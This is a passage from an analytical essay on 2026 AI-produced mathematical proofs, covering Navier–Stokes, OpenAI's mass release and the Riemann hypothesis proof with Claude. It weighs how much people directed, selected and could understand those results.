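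The staff then chose Navier–Stokes as the most promising target. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them among the groups. The group that found the proof, which involved about 10,000 agents, had received this help. It proved C and D about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce the Lean version.

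Quanta Magazine describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and that seems right. OpenAI mentions no idea about fluids that came from its staff. Like someone running a research department, they decided what to attempt, what to attempt first as practice and when to drop everything else. Codex did some of this work too, by picking out which insights were worth sharing.

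The effort also cost enough for those decisions to matter. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, which Willison calculates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounted for 130 billion of those, or $6.5 million at the same price.

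The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic employee who reran the August problems with Claude Fable. On 15 August they had proved that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force, but they had not solved Navier–Stokes. Scientific American traces the idea of using a force to cause the blow-up to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster had taken up their approach about a year earlier and worked on it with Alpöge and several language models.

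In a post on 8 September, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained that the approach builds up a flow in rounds, each of which adds a small, rapidly varying ripple to the flow from the round before. The existing flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and the next round then adds a finer one. Tao says Alpöge and Buckmaster's arguments contain significant AI input, so even here people supplied the programme and AI did much of the work needed to complete it.

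Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its first prompt after information about this unpublished work had reached the company, but he accuses nobody and says he does not know how OpenAI's model found its proof. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before its release, and says that the two sides' proofs differ significantly. It acknowledges the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force. In its announcement, OpenAI called it unlikely, but not impossible, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the company also says that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

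The direction objection gets some support even if OpenAI saw none of the pair's work, since news of what they were working on led the company to spend millions of dollars within days. But OpenAI didn't need to know which of the four versions of the problem was most promising, because it could afford to try them all.

### A fluid with nothing pushing it

OpenAI's theorem left open whether a viscous fluid can blow up without an external force. On 20 November, Tao (2026) announced in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster had used AI heavily to prove that it can, and that their proof had a Lean version. With Matei Coiculescu, they had also written a proof for the Euler equations without a force, a case that OpenAI's agents had solved by a different method in September.

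The Navier–Stokes proof relies on a symmetry of the equations. If *u*(*x*, *t*) is a solution without an outside force, then so is λ*u*(λ*x*, λ²*t*) for any positive λ. With λ = 2, the new flow is half the size of the old one, moves twice as fast and goes through the same motions in a quarter of the time. Suppose a flow turns into such a copy of itself after one second. It then turns into a still smaller copy after another quarter of a second, a smaller one again after a sixteenth of a second, and so on. These times add up to 4/3 of a second, and the speed grows without bound as that moment approaches. Mathematicians call a flow like this discretely self-similar.

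Finding one exactly is very hard, so the strategy is to have a computer find a flow that almost repeats itself in this way, then prove that an exact one lies nearby. The same idea works for the equation *x*² = 2. The guess 1.414 gives 1.999396, about 0.0006 too small. Near there, *x*² grows about 2.8 times as fast as *x*, so an exact solution must lie about 0.0002 above the guess. For a fluid, the guess is an entire flow, and controlling the error takes a long proof.

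Tao calls this one of the expected paths to the result, so specialists already knew the main idea, but no one had been able to carry it through. He adds that the paper still needs work before it counts as a properly written proof.

The theorem also shows that people sometimes direct AI badly. It implies that at least one of statements A and B is false, so in September OpenAI had set some of its agents an impossible task. OpenAI could hardly have known this, and asking for a proof and a disproof at the same time was a sensible approach that required no opinion about which was true.

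### Four thousand problems, mostly one prompt each

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an internal frontier model produced the results, and the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. A month earlier, OpenAI's staff had moved agents around and passed insights between groups, but nobody did either this time.

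Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) went through the release in its first few days in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI counts about 234 of the 372 problems (63%) as fully solved and another 100 or so (27%) as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which refute a general claim with a single object. The rest mostly prove or disprove universal statements by general argument, which suggests that the model isn't limited to problems that a clever search could settle.

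At the time, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. The share had reached about 45% by November, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error. Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

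They estimate, very roughly, that each result took 1 million to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. By that estimate, OpenAI's agents used at least 6,500 times as many tokens on Navier–Stokes as the model typically used on an October problem. This difference is weak evidence about the value of steering, because Navier–Stokes was presumably much harder than most of the October problems.

One October result didn't come from the standard procedure, and OpenAI's account of it is less detailed. It concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Every zero that matters lies in a vertical strip of width 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line. (Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis came the following month.) Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver along each edge of the strip, and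 the slivers get narrower higher up. The model ruled out zeros in an eighth of the width on each side. According to Leech and colleagues, it did this by using a new sieve (a technique for counting the numbers left after a series of exclusions) and by making two existing methods of comparison compatible. The number theorist Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined that anyone would prove such a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

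### Yang–Mills, spanning trees and class groups

Yang–Mills theory extends the mathematics of electromagnetism to forces whose carriers also act on one another, such as the gluons that bind quarks together. Physicists have calculated with the quantum version for decades without a proof that it makes sense as a mathematical object in four dimensions. Solving the Millennium problem requires that proof, along with a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", a minimum energy above zero for any particle in it. OpenAI's October proof settles the first part, but the second was still open in late November.

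Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. But *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) gives the committee's view that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof builds on. Mathematicians had made the same complaint about the August results. This problem makes the third column of the table hard to fill in, because an idea can be new to the problem but old in the literature, and the company that owns the model has an interest in calling it new.

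Who did what is clearest for the spanning tree result. The problem is to connect a set of points as cheaply as possible, given the price of every available link. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found a method whose expected running time is proportional to the number of links, but it relies on random choices. No one knew whether a method without randomness could be as fast until Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted their paper. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the argument.

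Three researchers have little reason to understate their own contribution, so their account is better evidence of AI's share than a company's description of its own product. People contributed at the end of the process instead of the beginning. They took an argument that a machine had found and made it easier for others to use. That work is closer to the teaching and selection objections than to the direction objection.

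Google DeepMind's result concerns class groups, which measure how badly unique factorisation fails in a number system. Among the ordinary whole numbers, 6 factors only as 2 × 3. If √−5 is allowed, 6 also equals (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down further. In the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each possible class group should occur. For one large family of number systems, they predicted that a group with twice as many symmetries should occur half as often. Two groups with nine elements can appear as the part of a class group belonging to the prime 3. One has 6 symmetries and the other has 48, so the first should appear eight times as often.

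Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents using an internal version of Gemini 4 proved one case of the conjecture under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. "Guidance" could mean anything from choosing the case to suggesting the decisive lemma, and the difference matters for testing the direction objection.

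### How much the steering was worth

AI did most of the proving in every case where the accounts are detailed enough to judge. People's contribution after choosing the problem hasn't steadily shrunk. The October release needed almost none, yet Pagano was guiding agents in December. The most likely explanation is that some problems need more guidance than others. A strong model can finish many open problems without help, but people still intervene when it gets stuck or when they have a research programme of their own.

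This fits part of Borretti's prediction. If one prompt is enough to solve a problem, a mathematician who insists on suggesting a method will sometimes make the result worse. But each October prompt still contained a question, and OpenAI needed a source for all 4,000 questions.

The release did reduce the value of judging which problems are within reach. OpenAI's model advanced 372 of 4,000 problems, or 9.3%, so a mathematician who can afford 100 attempts and picks problems at random can expect about nine successes. A colleague who is good at judging which problems are within reach might get twenty. OpenAI didn't need that skill because it could try every problem. If each failure cost as much as a success, the estimate by Leech and colleagues puts the cost of trying all 4,000 at $400,000 to $4 million, less than Navier–Stokes alone would cost at public prices.

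Even when problems are easy to attempt, someone still has to judge which answers would be worth having. A reader with a month to spend has to choose among 722 papers, and a high success rate makes that choice harder. AI has begun to help with this judgement. Leech and colleagues say the solved problems include 90 of the 500 most important in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. However, the models were ranking questions that people had already asked, and whether they agree with mathematicians about importance is a separate question.

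### Did any AI choose its own questions?

Borretti describes a person giving an AI a proof checker and leaving it to work alone. None of the six cases matches that arrangement. People supplied the problems: the two Millennium problems were on a list from 2000, Cohen and Lenstra had published their conjecture, and OpenAI posed the October problems to its model.

An AI would need more than a proof checker to determine what is worth proving. Lean accepts a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 as readily as a proof about fluids, so a model rewarded for every accepted proof could go on to prove 2 + 1 = 3 and continue with similar sums forever. One possible measure of a result's worth is its usefulness in other proofs. A lemma that takes 100 lines to prove but shortens each of 50 later proofs by ten lines saves 400 lines overall, and a computer can count that without any human opinion.

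Programs much weaker than today's models have produced questions that mathematicians worked on. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that generated conjectured inequalities about networks. One conjecture was that the average distance between two points in a connected network never exceeds the size of the largest set of points with no direct links between them. In a chain of four points, for example, the average distance is 10/6, or about 1.7, and the largest such set has two points. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988.

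To keep Graffiti from producing too many dull statements, Fajtlowicz made it keep a new inequality only if, for at least one stored network, it gave a sharper bound than every inequality already kept. With this crude rule, the program produced questions that good mathematicians were willing to spend time on. Graffiti therefore makes Borretti's prediction more plausible, although Fajtlowicz chose the subject, the quantities to compare and the rule.

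Some of the recent work comes closer to this than the table suggests. Axios reports in *AI is changing math* that an unreleased version of Claude made a major improvement on decades-old work related to the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said this showed AI doing interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it". However, Anthropic's employees had given Claude the problem. They asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and, after a first run failed, to "believe in yourself". Claude coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half and produced an improved bound, but did not prove the hypothesis.

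Sutherland's remark makes sense in light of that last step. Someone who asks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has not specified a weaker result, such as a particular strip from which to exclude zeros. Likewise, asking for a solution to a general problem does not specify which special cases to solve, as some of the October results did. Choosing a weaker statement that is still worth proving is a large part of a mathematician's work, and AI appears to be doing some of it. How freely the models chose is uncertain, since OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the October results.

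The October papers also build on one another. Leech and colleagues describe a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, a variant of a problem that David Hilbert posed in 1900. The proof depends on two other new theorems from the same release. Four papers in the release cite the result on zeros, and Leech and colleagues also point to a follow-up paper. So further research already uses AI's theorems. A theory would go further by giving mathematicians new objects to study and questions about them that nobody had thought to ask. None of the six cases has yet produced a theory that mathematicians have taken up.

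AI companies may soon have a stronger reason to let their models pose problems. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's September warning that AI is mining the stock of good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Tao also feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising directions, because even a rumour could now set off an enormous AI effort to solve the problem first. If people pose fewer problems in public while models solve more of them, companies will have to hire people to invent problems or get the models to do it.

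### What companies leave out

Companies decide which results to announce and gain little from announcing failures. The October release is better than most because OpenAI gave the number of problems it had tried, which it didn't do in August. Without that figure, readers would have known about the 372 successes but not the other 3,628 problems.

Leaving out the failures also makes the estimated price too low. If the model succeeds on 9.3% of problems and a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, each advance costs almost eleven times the price of a single attempt. An estimate of $100 to $1,000 then becomes about $1,100 to $11,000. Failed attempts may cost more than successful ones, because a model can stop when it finds a proof but otherwise continues until its budget runs out.

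Even an honest list of failures would be hard to interpret, because people stop some attempts early. In September OpenAI set agents to work on all six open Millennium problems and announced a solution to one, Navier–Stokes. It had moved agents off the other five once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so nobody can tell how those attempts would have gone.

Selection also makes the absence of AI-posed questions weaker evidence that AI can't pose good ones. A company that wants attention will choose problems that people already recognise, so an impressive theorem that answers a question nobody had asked could remain unread on its servers. Suppose, for illustration, that if AI could pose good questions, there would still be an 80% chance that all six of these prominent results answered human ones. If it couldn't, the chance would be 100%. Seeing six human questions would then multiply the odds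 that AI can't pose good questions by only 1.25 (100 / 80).

A direct comparison would involve giving one copy of a model a list of problems chosen by mathematicians, and giving a second copy, with the same computing budget, only Lean and mathlib. Mathematicians would then judge the theorems without knowing which copy had produced them, and perhaps judge them again after five years, when they could see which results others had built on. None of the six cases includes such a comparison. OpenAI could come close to one by publishing what its agents produced before and after staff redirected them, although the agents had more time and a better model afterwards.

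## Whether people can understand the proofs

Anyone can confirm that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 by adding them one at a time. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026), a defence of pure mathematics, compares this with writing the list forwards, then backwards underneath, and adding up each column. Each of the 100 columns comes to 101, so the two lists total 10,100 and one list totals 5,050. Both methods give the right answer, but only the second shows why it is right, and it works just as quickly for the numbers up to a million.

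When Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians know about as much as they would after the long addition. Borretti expects them to learn little more than that. He predicts that AI's results will become too deep for anyone to study, and that other AIs will use them without waiting for people to understand them.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … for any number *s* greater than 1, and which mathematicians extend to the complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of ½.

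The zeros control how much the number of primes differs from a simple estimate, in which a number near *x* has a 1 in log *x* chance of being prime. There are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and the estimate is too high by 3,104. The hypothesis implies that the error there is less than about 92,000, and that in general it grows at most slightly faster than √*x*. Alpöge's proof also covers a generalised hypothesis about related functions, which govern the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

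*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of the announcement, in which Alpöge says he had Claude work with him on combining two very different ideas that worked in a simpler setting. He says he guided the work to the right situation to copy them in, and that Claude far outpaced him after that.

The argument is based on one that Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s to prove a version of the hypothesis for finite number systems. Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most 100 points. Repeated zeros have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated them with a chain of "theta lifts", each turning one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum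 over numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts, or 1,000 for a sum up to a million.

Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October, with a related result from OpenAI's big release, and ends on 16 November. A person chose the problem and supplied the approach, so the proof supports the direction objection more than the one-prompt October results do. But he admits he presented the argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it.

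He published about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no paper. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. One of those checkers verified the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

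On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil also posted a readable 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours, and it didn't yet work. The proof Alpöge announced was correct, but nobody had read it.

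### What readers had by early December

Alpöge wrote that he felt strongly that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately". He had generated a version in ordinary mathematical language but thought it too unreadable to post. The announcement put its length at more than 250,000 pages, a figure he later called a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. However, *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the 250,000 pages did exist but that nobody should have taken them for a serious explanation.

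Other people began explaining the proof almost immediately. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the proof into one hard estimate and two steps that specialists understand well.

The well-understood part is simple enough to sketch. A zero with real part β makes a certain weighted sum over the primes swing up and down by roughly *x*^β. If there were a zero at β = 0.75, the swings at *x* = 10⁸ would be about a million in size. The hard estimate shows that sums of this kind can be at most slightly more than √*x*, which is about 10,000 here. A swing of a million would exceed that limit, so the zero can't exist. The estimate only limits how high the sum can go, but that is enough because these swings go up as well as down. The same reasoning rules out every zero to the right of the line. A symmetry of the zeta function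 pairs each zero on the left with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

It is much harder to explain why the ceiling holds. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page working guide, which he wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini and last revised on 22 November. It deduces the hypothesis from the ceiling and reduces the ceiling to thirteen numbered statements in classical language, but doesn't fully prove any of them. Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), dated 2 December, gives a shorter derivation that requires bounding the sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. It also stops before the central arithmetic bound.

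So twelve days after the announcement, people could understand how the estimate implies the hypothesis, but still had no complete, readable proof of the estimate. They wanted one, and on 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

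### Forty-two years of reading

At an assumed 200 lines an hour, reading 17 million lines of Lean would take 85,000 hours, or about 42 years at 2,000 hours a year. Someone who started after a doctorate would finish around retirement age. This looks like what Borretti predicted in his answer to the study objection. In September, after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) had raised the same fear of proofs that no mind could fathom "in a single human life".

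The figure was out of date five days later. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, other Anthropic staff and Claude published a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Reading it at the same speed would take 380 hours, or less than ten working weeks. The proof passed checks by Rubinstein's team and Sutherland.

Volunteers had already tried to shorten the original by deleting code that the final theorems never use. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that this removed only about 8% and that the trimmed version never compiled. The big reduction came from reworking the argument. Alpöge had just admitted that simplifying it was harder than he expected.

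Even 380 hours is a poor measure of how long the proof takes to learn. Jay reports that the final argument needs only 6.6% of the original code. The rest builds tools, many of them established theories that mathlib lacked and that a number theorist may already know. But Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. A newcomer would have to learn much of that before understanding even the first line.

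Fermat's Last Theorem is a clearer example of the problem with counting lines. Andrew Wiles published the proof in 1995, and specialists have studied and taught it ever since. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recounts that in autumn 2026 Claude finished a Lean version of about 14 million lines in eleven days. By the same arithmetic, that version would take 35 years to read, but people had already understood the theorem for decades without reading any of it.

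Shorter code can also be harder to follow. Sernau's group released a second edition for human readers, with more explanation and a clearer structure, and it is about four times as long as the compact one. Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to less than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, assuming the same ratio as for the original, 250,000 pages for 14.7 million lines of code. Using Landymore's figure of 60,000 pages instead gives about 310. Both estimates are probably too low, since a line of the compact code contains much more than a line of the original.

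The first version of an AI proof is therefore a bad guide to how long people will need to study it. This weakens but doesn't refute Borretti's answer to the study objection. He was writing about what AI will eventually be able to do, and even if the proof of one theorem gets shorter, the frontier as a whole could still advance faster than anyone can follow.

### Using a theorem without understanding it

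Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that assume the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis was proved in November, so all of these results now hold without that assumption.

In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, but its guarantee depended on the generalised hypothesis. Eric Bach later showed that, on this assumption, it is enough to run a short calculation with each whole number up to 2(log *n*)². For a 100-digit number that means about 106,000 calculations. The test now comes with a full guarantee, and programmers can rely on it without knowing anything about theta lifts. (The practical gain is small, because another fast test has had such a guarantee since 2002.)

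This is good evidence for Borretti's answer to the understanding objection. People can use a theorem without understanding its proof, but they do need to understand the proof to adapt its method to another problem. For example, the generalised hypothesis covers only one family of functions, and extending the proof to others requires knowing which steps depend on that family. An AI might be able to do this too, in which case people wouldn't have to.

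In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede deny that the Lean code is a proof. They want to define a proof as something people can share, understand and gain insight from. They admit that proofs by human mathematicians are often incomplete, rely on background knowledge and contain small mistakes. Their definition describes what readers of the Riemann proof still lack, but Miller's test is just as reliable whether or not Alpöge's code is called a proof.

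To qualify for one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prizes, a solution has to appear in an eligible publication, wait at least two years and gain broad acceptance among mathematicians, according to Radar Digital. Alpöge will therefore probably need a readable paper to collect the money, though people can use the theorem without one.

Borretti (2026) wrote about the proof in *Re: Riemann*, the day after Alpöge announced it. He compares the announcement with Ayn Rand's account of the Apollo 11 launch, which she saw as a display of human greatness, and with a Diego Rivera mural in which a worker at the controls of a machine sits at the centre of the universe. In Alpöge's announcement, he writes, "humanity is not at the center. Claude is at the center." He calls this a betrayal and a surrender, but he doesn't ask whether anyone can read the proof.

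In August Borretti tried to help readers accept that mathematicians would lose their role, but in November he was angry at people who seemed pleased about it. His new post adds no evidence that AI mathematics is beyond human understanding. It also calls people "passive recipients" of what Claude provides, which is unfair to someone who spent six weeks directing the work and to the volunteers who began checking and trimming the proof within hours. The phrase better fits the final stage of the discovery, when, by Alpöge's account, he was mostly looking on in awe.

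### An expert reads a proof in his own subject

Henry Yuen was as well prepared as anyone to read the August proof about quantum games, which builds on his 2016 theorem. He had proved that the players' chance of winning all *n* copies of a game shrinks polynomially as *n* grows, but left open whether it shrinks exponentially. With 100 copies, for example, a chance of 1/*n* is 1 in 100, while a chance of 0.9^*n* is about 1 in 38,000.

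Mowshowitz's August post reprints Yuen's first reaction. Yuen could see that the proof gets past the limits of his strategy with techniques that experts in neighbouring fields probably know. He presumed the proof was correct and thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon. He couldn't tell why anyone would have tried this approach, whether it belongs to a broader theory, or what else the techniques might prove.

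The writing made this worse. The paper goes through the routine set-up at length, then introduces the crucial step deep in Section 4 without pointing out its importance. This step is an operation that aligns a set of quantum states with one another. Yuen said that when a person writes a paper like this, he gets suspicious about what they are trying to hide. He called the model's account of how it found the proof interesting but opaque, because it goes from the problem to the key idea in one leap of intuition.

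Yuen then spent about an hour asking ChatGPT his questions. He found it frustrating because the answers mixed the jargon of physicists, operator algebraists and quantum information theorists. Borretti predicts that AI will be better than people at explaining mathematics, but in August ChatGPT couldn't satisfy the reader who knew the problem best. An hour with one chatbot is a small test, though. Yuen may also have been asking for a broader theory behind the proof that nobody had worked out yet, in which case a good teacher would have had to invent one.

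Other readers have the same complaint. Elliot Glazer said that Astra and Sol's biggest weakness is failing to identify the hard parts of a proof when explaining it to people. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes proofs that are "too slickly written", with routine and difficult steps presented as equally easy. People usually leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers use these to decide where to slow down. The paper also says AI texts often fail to explain how a result relates to earlier work. It expects AI to improve at all this, though good exposition is a much less clearly defined training target than a proof that Lean accepts.

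Two studies have looked for differences between AI and human proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) measured the distance between each step and the earlier results it relies on. The average was 111.2 in AI proofs and 86.3 in human ones, because AI tends to rebuild things from the foundations where a person would cite an established shortcut. Based on older research on machine-made proofs, the researchers expect longer distances to make a proof harder to read, but they add that readers who know about this habit can learn to expect it.

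Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured how well formal proofs avoid repetition. If a ten-line argument comes up 20 times, writing it out each time takes 200 lines. A mathematician who proves it once as a lemma and then cites it in one line each time compresses this to 30. Aryal found that AI proofs achieve 31% of the possible compression, against 73% for proofs in mathlib. Part of the gap comes from automated tactics, which are commands that tell Lean to fill in steps. Among proofs that use no automated tactics, the figures are 55% for AI and 86% for mathlib.

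Good lemmas save space, and each one gives the reader an idea to remember in place of a page of steps. A proof with few lemmas may be like adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one, where every step is correct but the reader learns no pattern.

### Building on what AI found

People can show that they understand an argument by deriving something new from it. They have had many chances to do this with AI results since May, when AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős.

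Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of 1, nearly every point has four neighbours at distance 1, so there are about 2*n* pairs, since each pair uses two points. If the grid is shrunk by a factor of √65, nearly every point has 16 others at distance 1, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and the number of pairs rises to about 8*n*. Using numbers that are the sum of two squares in more ways raises the multiple of *n* further, but very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for any positive ε, however small, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. The disproof means that for some fixed positive ε, arbitrarily large sets of points exceed this limit.

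A disproof like this gives people specific arrangements of points to examine, which is often a better place to start than a long chain of estimates. They can ask what the new arrangements have that the grid lacks, and whether the same trick works for other distances or in more dimensions.

*Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists about ten people who had written Lean proofs from OpenAI's October results within weeks of their release. Joris Roos turned OpenAI's argument for one estimate into a blueprint, a plan that breaks a proof into small steps, and formalised it. Others refined OpenAI's result about zeros of the zeta function or used it to prove facts about class numbers. OpenAI had also proved a bound on how quickly computers can multiply matrices of complex numbers, and Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam extended it to every field, meaning any number system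 in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

That extension is better evidence of understanding than a Lean copy of the original proof. The complex numbers have properties that many fields lack, such as a square root for every number. To extend the theorem to all fields, someone has to find the steps in the proof that use those properties and replace them. However, mathematicians now write much of their Lean code with AI, and a person can ask a model to generalise a theorem without understanding either proof. It is therefore hard to know how much of this Navot and Zuiddam worked out for themselves.

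### Can people digest the results, and will they?

In August, Glazer dismissed what he called "the incomprehensible marvels prediction". The phrase sounds like Borretti's world of marvellous devices that nobody understands, and Glazer's answer covers technological breakthroughs as well as mathematics. Daniel Litt replied to Glazer, and Alex Kontorovich then joined in. But Glazer doesn't name Borretti, and none of the three mentions the essay in the exchange that Mowshowitz reprints.

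Glazer thinks important results will always contain pieces that people can digest, as small as they like. The Riemann proof supports him so far. A newcomer can follow the step from the ceiling to the zeros, Stepanov's trick with repeated zeros fits in a paragraph, and Rubinstein has broken the hard estimate into thirteen statements that a number theorist can read. But Aaronson, whom Torres also cites, expects distilling the ideas to take years. If the thirteen statements have only enormous proofs, Glazer's claim will hold for the outline of the proof but not for its core.

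Litt agrees with Glazer but worries that people might stop bothering to digest what AI finds. They have made the effort for the Riemann hypothesis, but that is the most famous problem in mathematics, and few of the 722 October papers will draw a comparable audience. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) predicts that human attention will become the scarce resource as proofs become easier to produce. It also discusses what it would mean for a community to know a result that none of its members has read, which may soon be common for the less famous October results.

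Kontorovich asked what people would get out of producing mathematics that they find no value in. He has since written his own Lean proof of one of the October results on the zeta function, although OpenAI had already proved it. That suggests he got something out of writing the proof besides knowing that the theorem was true.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak offers the most hopeful argument in *Math after AI*. He says people have much the same brains as their cave-dwelling ancestors, yet undergraduates learn quantum mechanics, which took brilliant scientists generations to develop. Abstraction made this possible, and Barak expects AI to use it to compress its findings into a form people can follow. He accepts that people may not follow every step, just as nobody checks by hand that a program has multiplied two large numbers correctly.

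The multiplication example works because people are skipping the steps of a method they already understand. Readers of the Riemann proof, however, know what the ceiling on the prime sum is but not yet why it holds. Aryal's figures also suggest that AI doesn't compress its proofs very well on its own. The best reply to that is Sernau's rewriting, which shows that people and Claude together can compress a proof enormously once someone decides it is worth doing.

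Borretti could accept all this and still doubt that people would read the explanations. Barak's history doesn't resolve that doubt, because people compressed quantum mechanics for students who needed it to do physics. If AI does the physics, fewer people would have a reason to read the explanations, though they might still be excellent.

### Who decides what goes into mathlib

Borretti predicts that AIs will build mathlib on their own and design it better than people would. For now, people run the library. Anyone can propose an addition, but reviewers must check it and a maintainer must approve it before it goes in. The community has been training more reviewers, and its blog has an account of a "Mathlib Reviewer Bootcamp" from 2026.

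Most of AI's Lean code is outside mathlib. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks Alpöge's 17 million lines are probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written, and Jay estimates that they are seven times the size of mathlib. The original proof builds on mathlib but isn't part of it. It would not have been a good addition, because only one of its 175,187 files contained any comments.

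Reviewers could not keep up if AIs sent them everything. Claude wrote its version of Fermat's Last Theorem at an average of nearly 1.3 million lines a day. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour for eight hours gets through 1,600, so keeping pace with that project would take about 800 reviewers. Either AI would have to do much of the reviewing, or the library would have to reject most of the code.

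Mathlib's human reviewers mattered for the Riemann proof in a way that Borretti's answer to the selection objection doesn't consider. Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the claim in English, but mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted. The people checking the proof put this statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. They could accept the proof within a day because other people had already agreed on the formal statement it had to prove.

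## Controlled tests of AI research judgement and teaching

A famous proof is poor evidence of good judgement, because a large budget can make up for bad choices. A controlled test removes that advantage by giving people and AI the same task and limits. Researchers have begun to run such tests on research judgement and teaching, two abilities in which Borretti expects AI to surpass people.

### Choosing experiments

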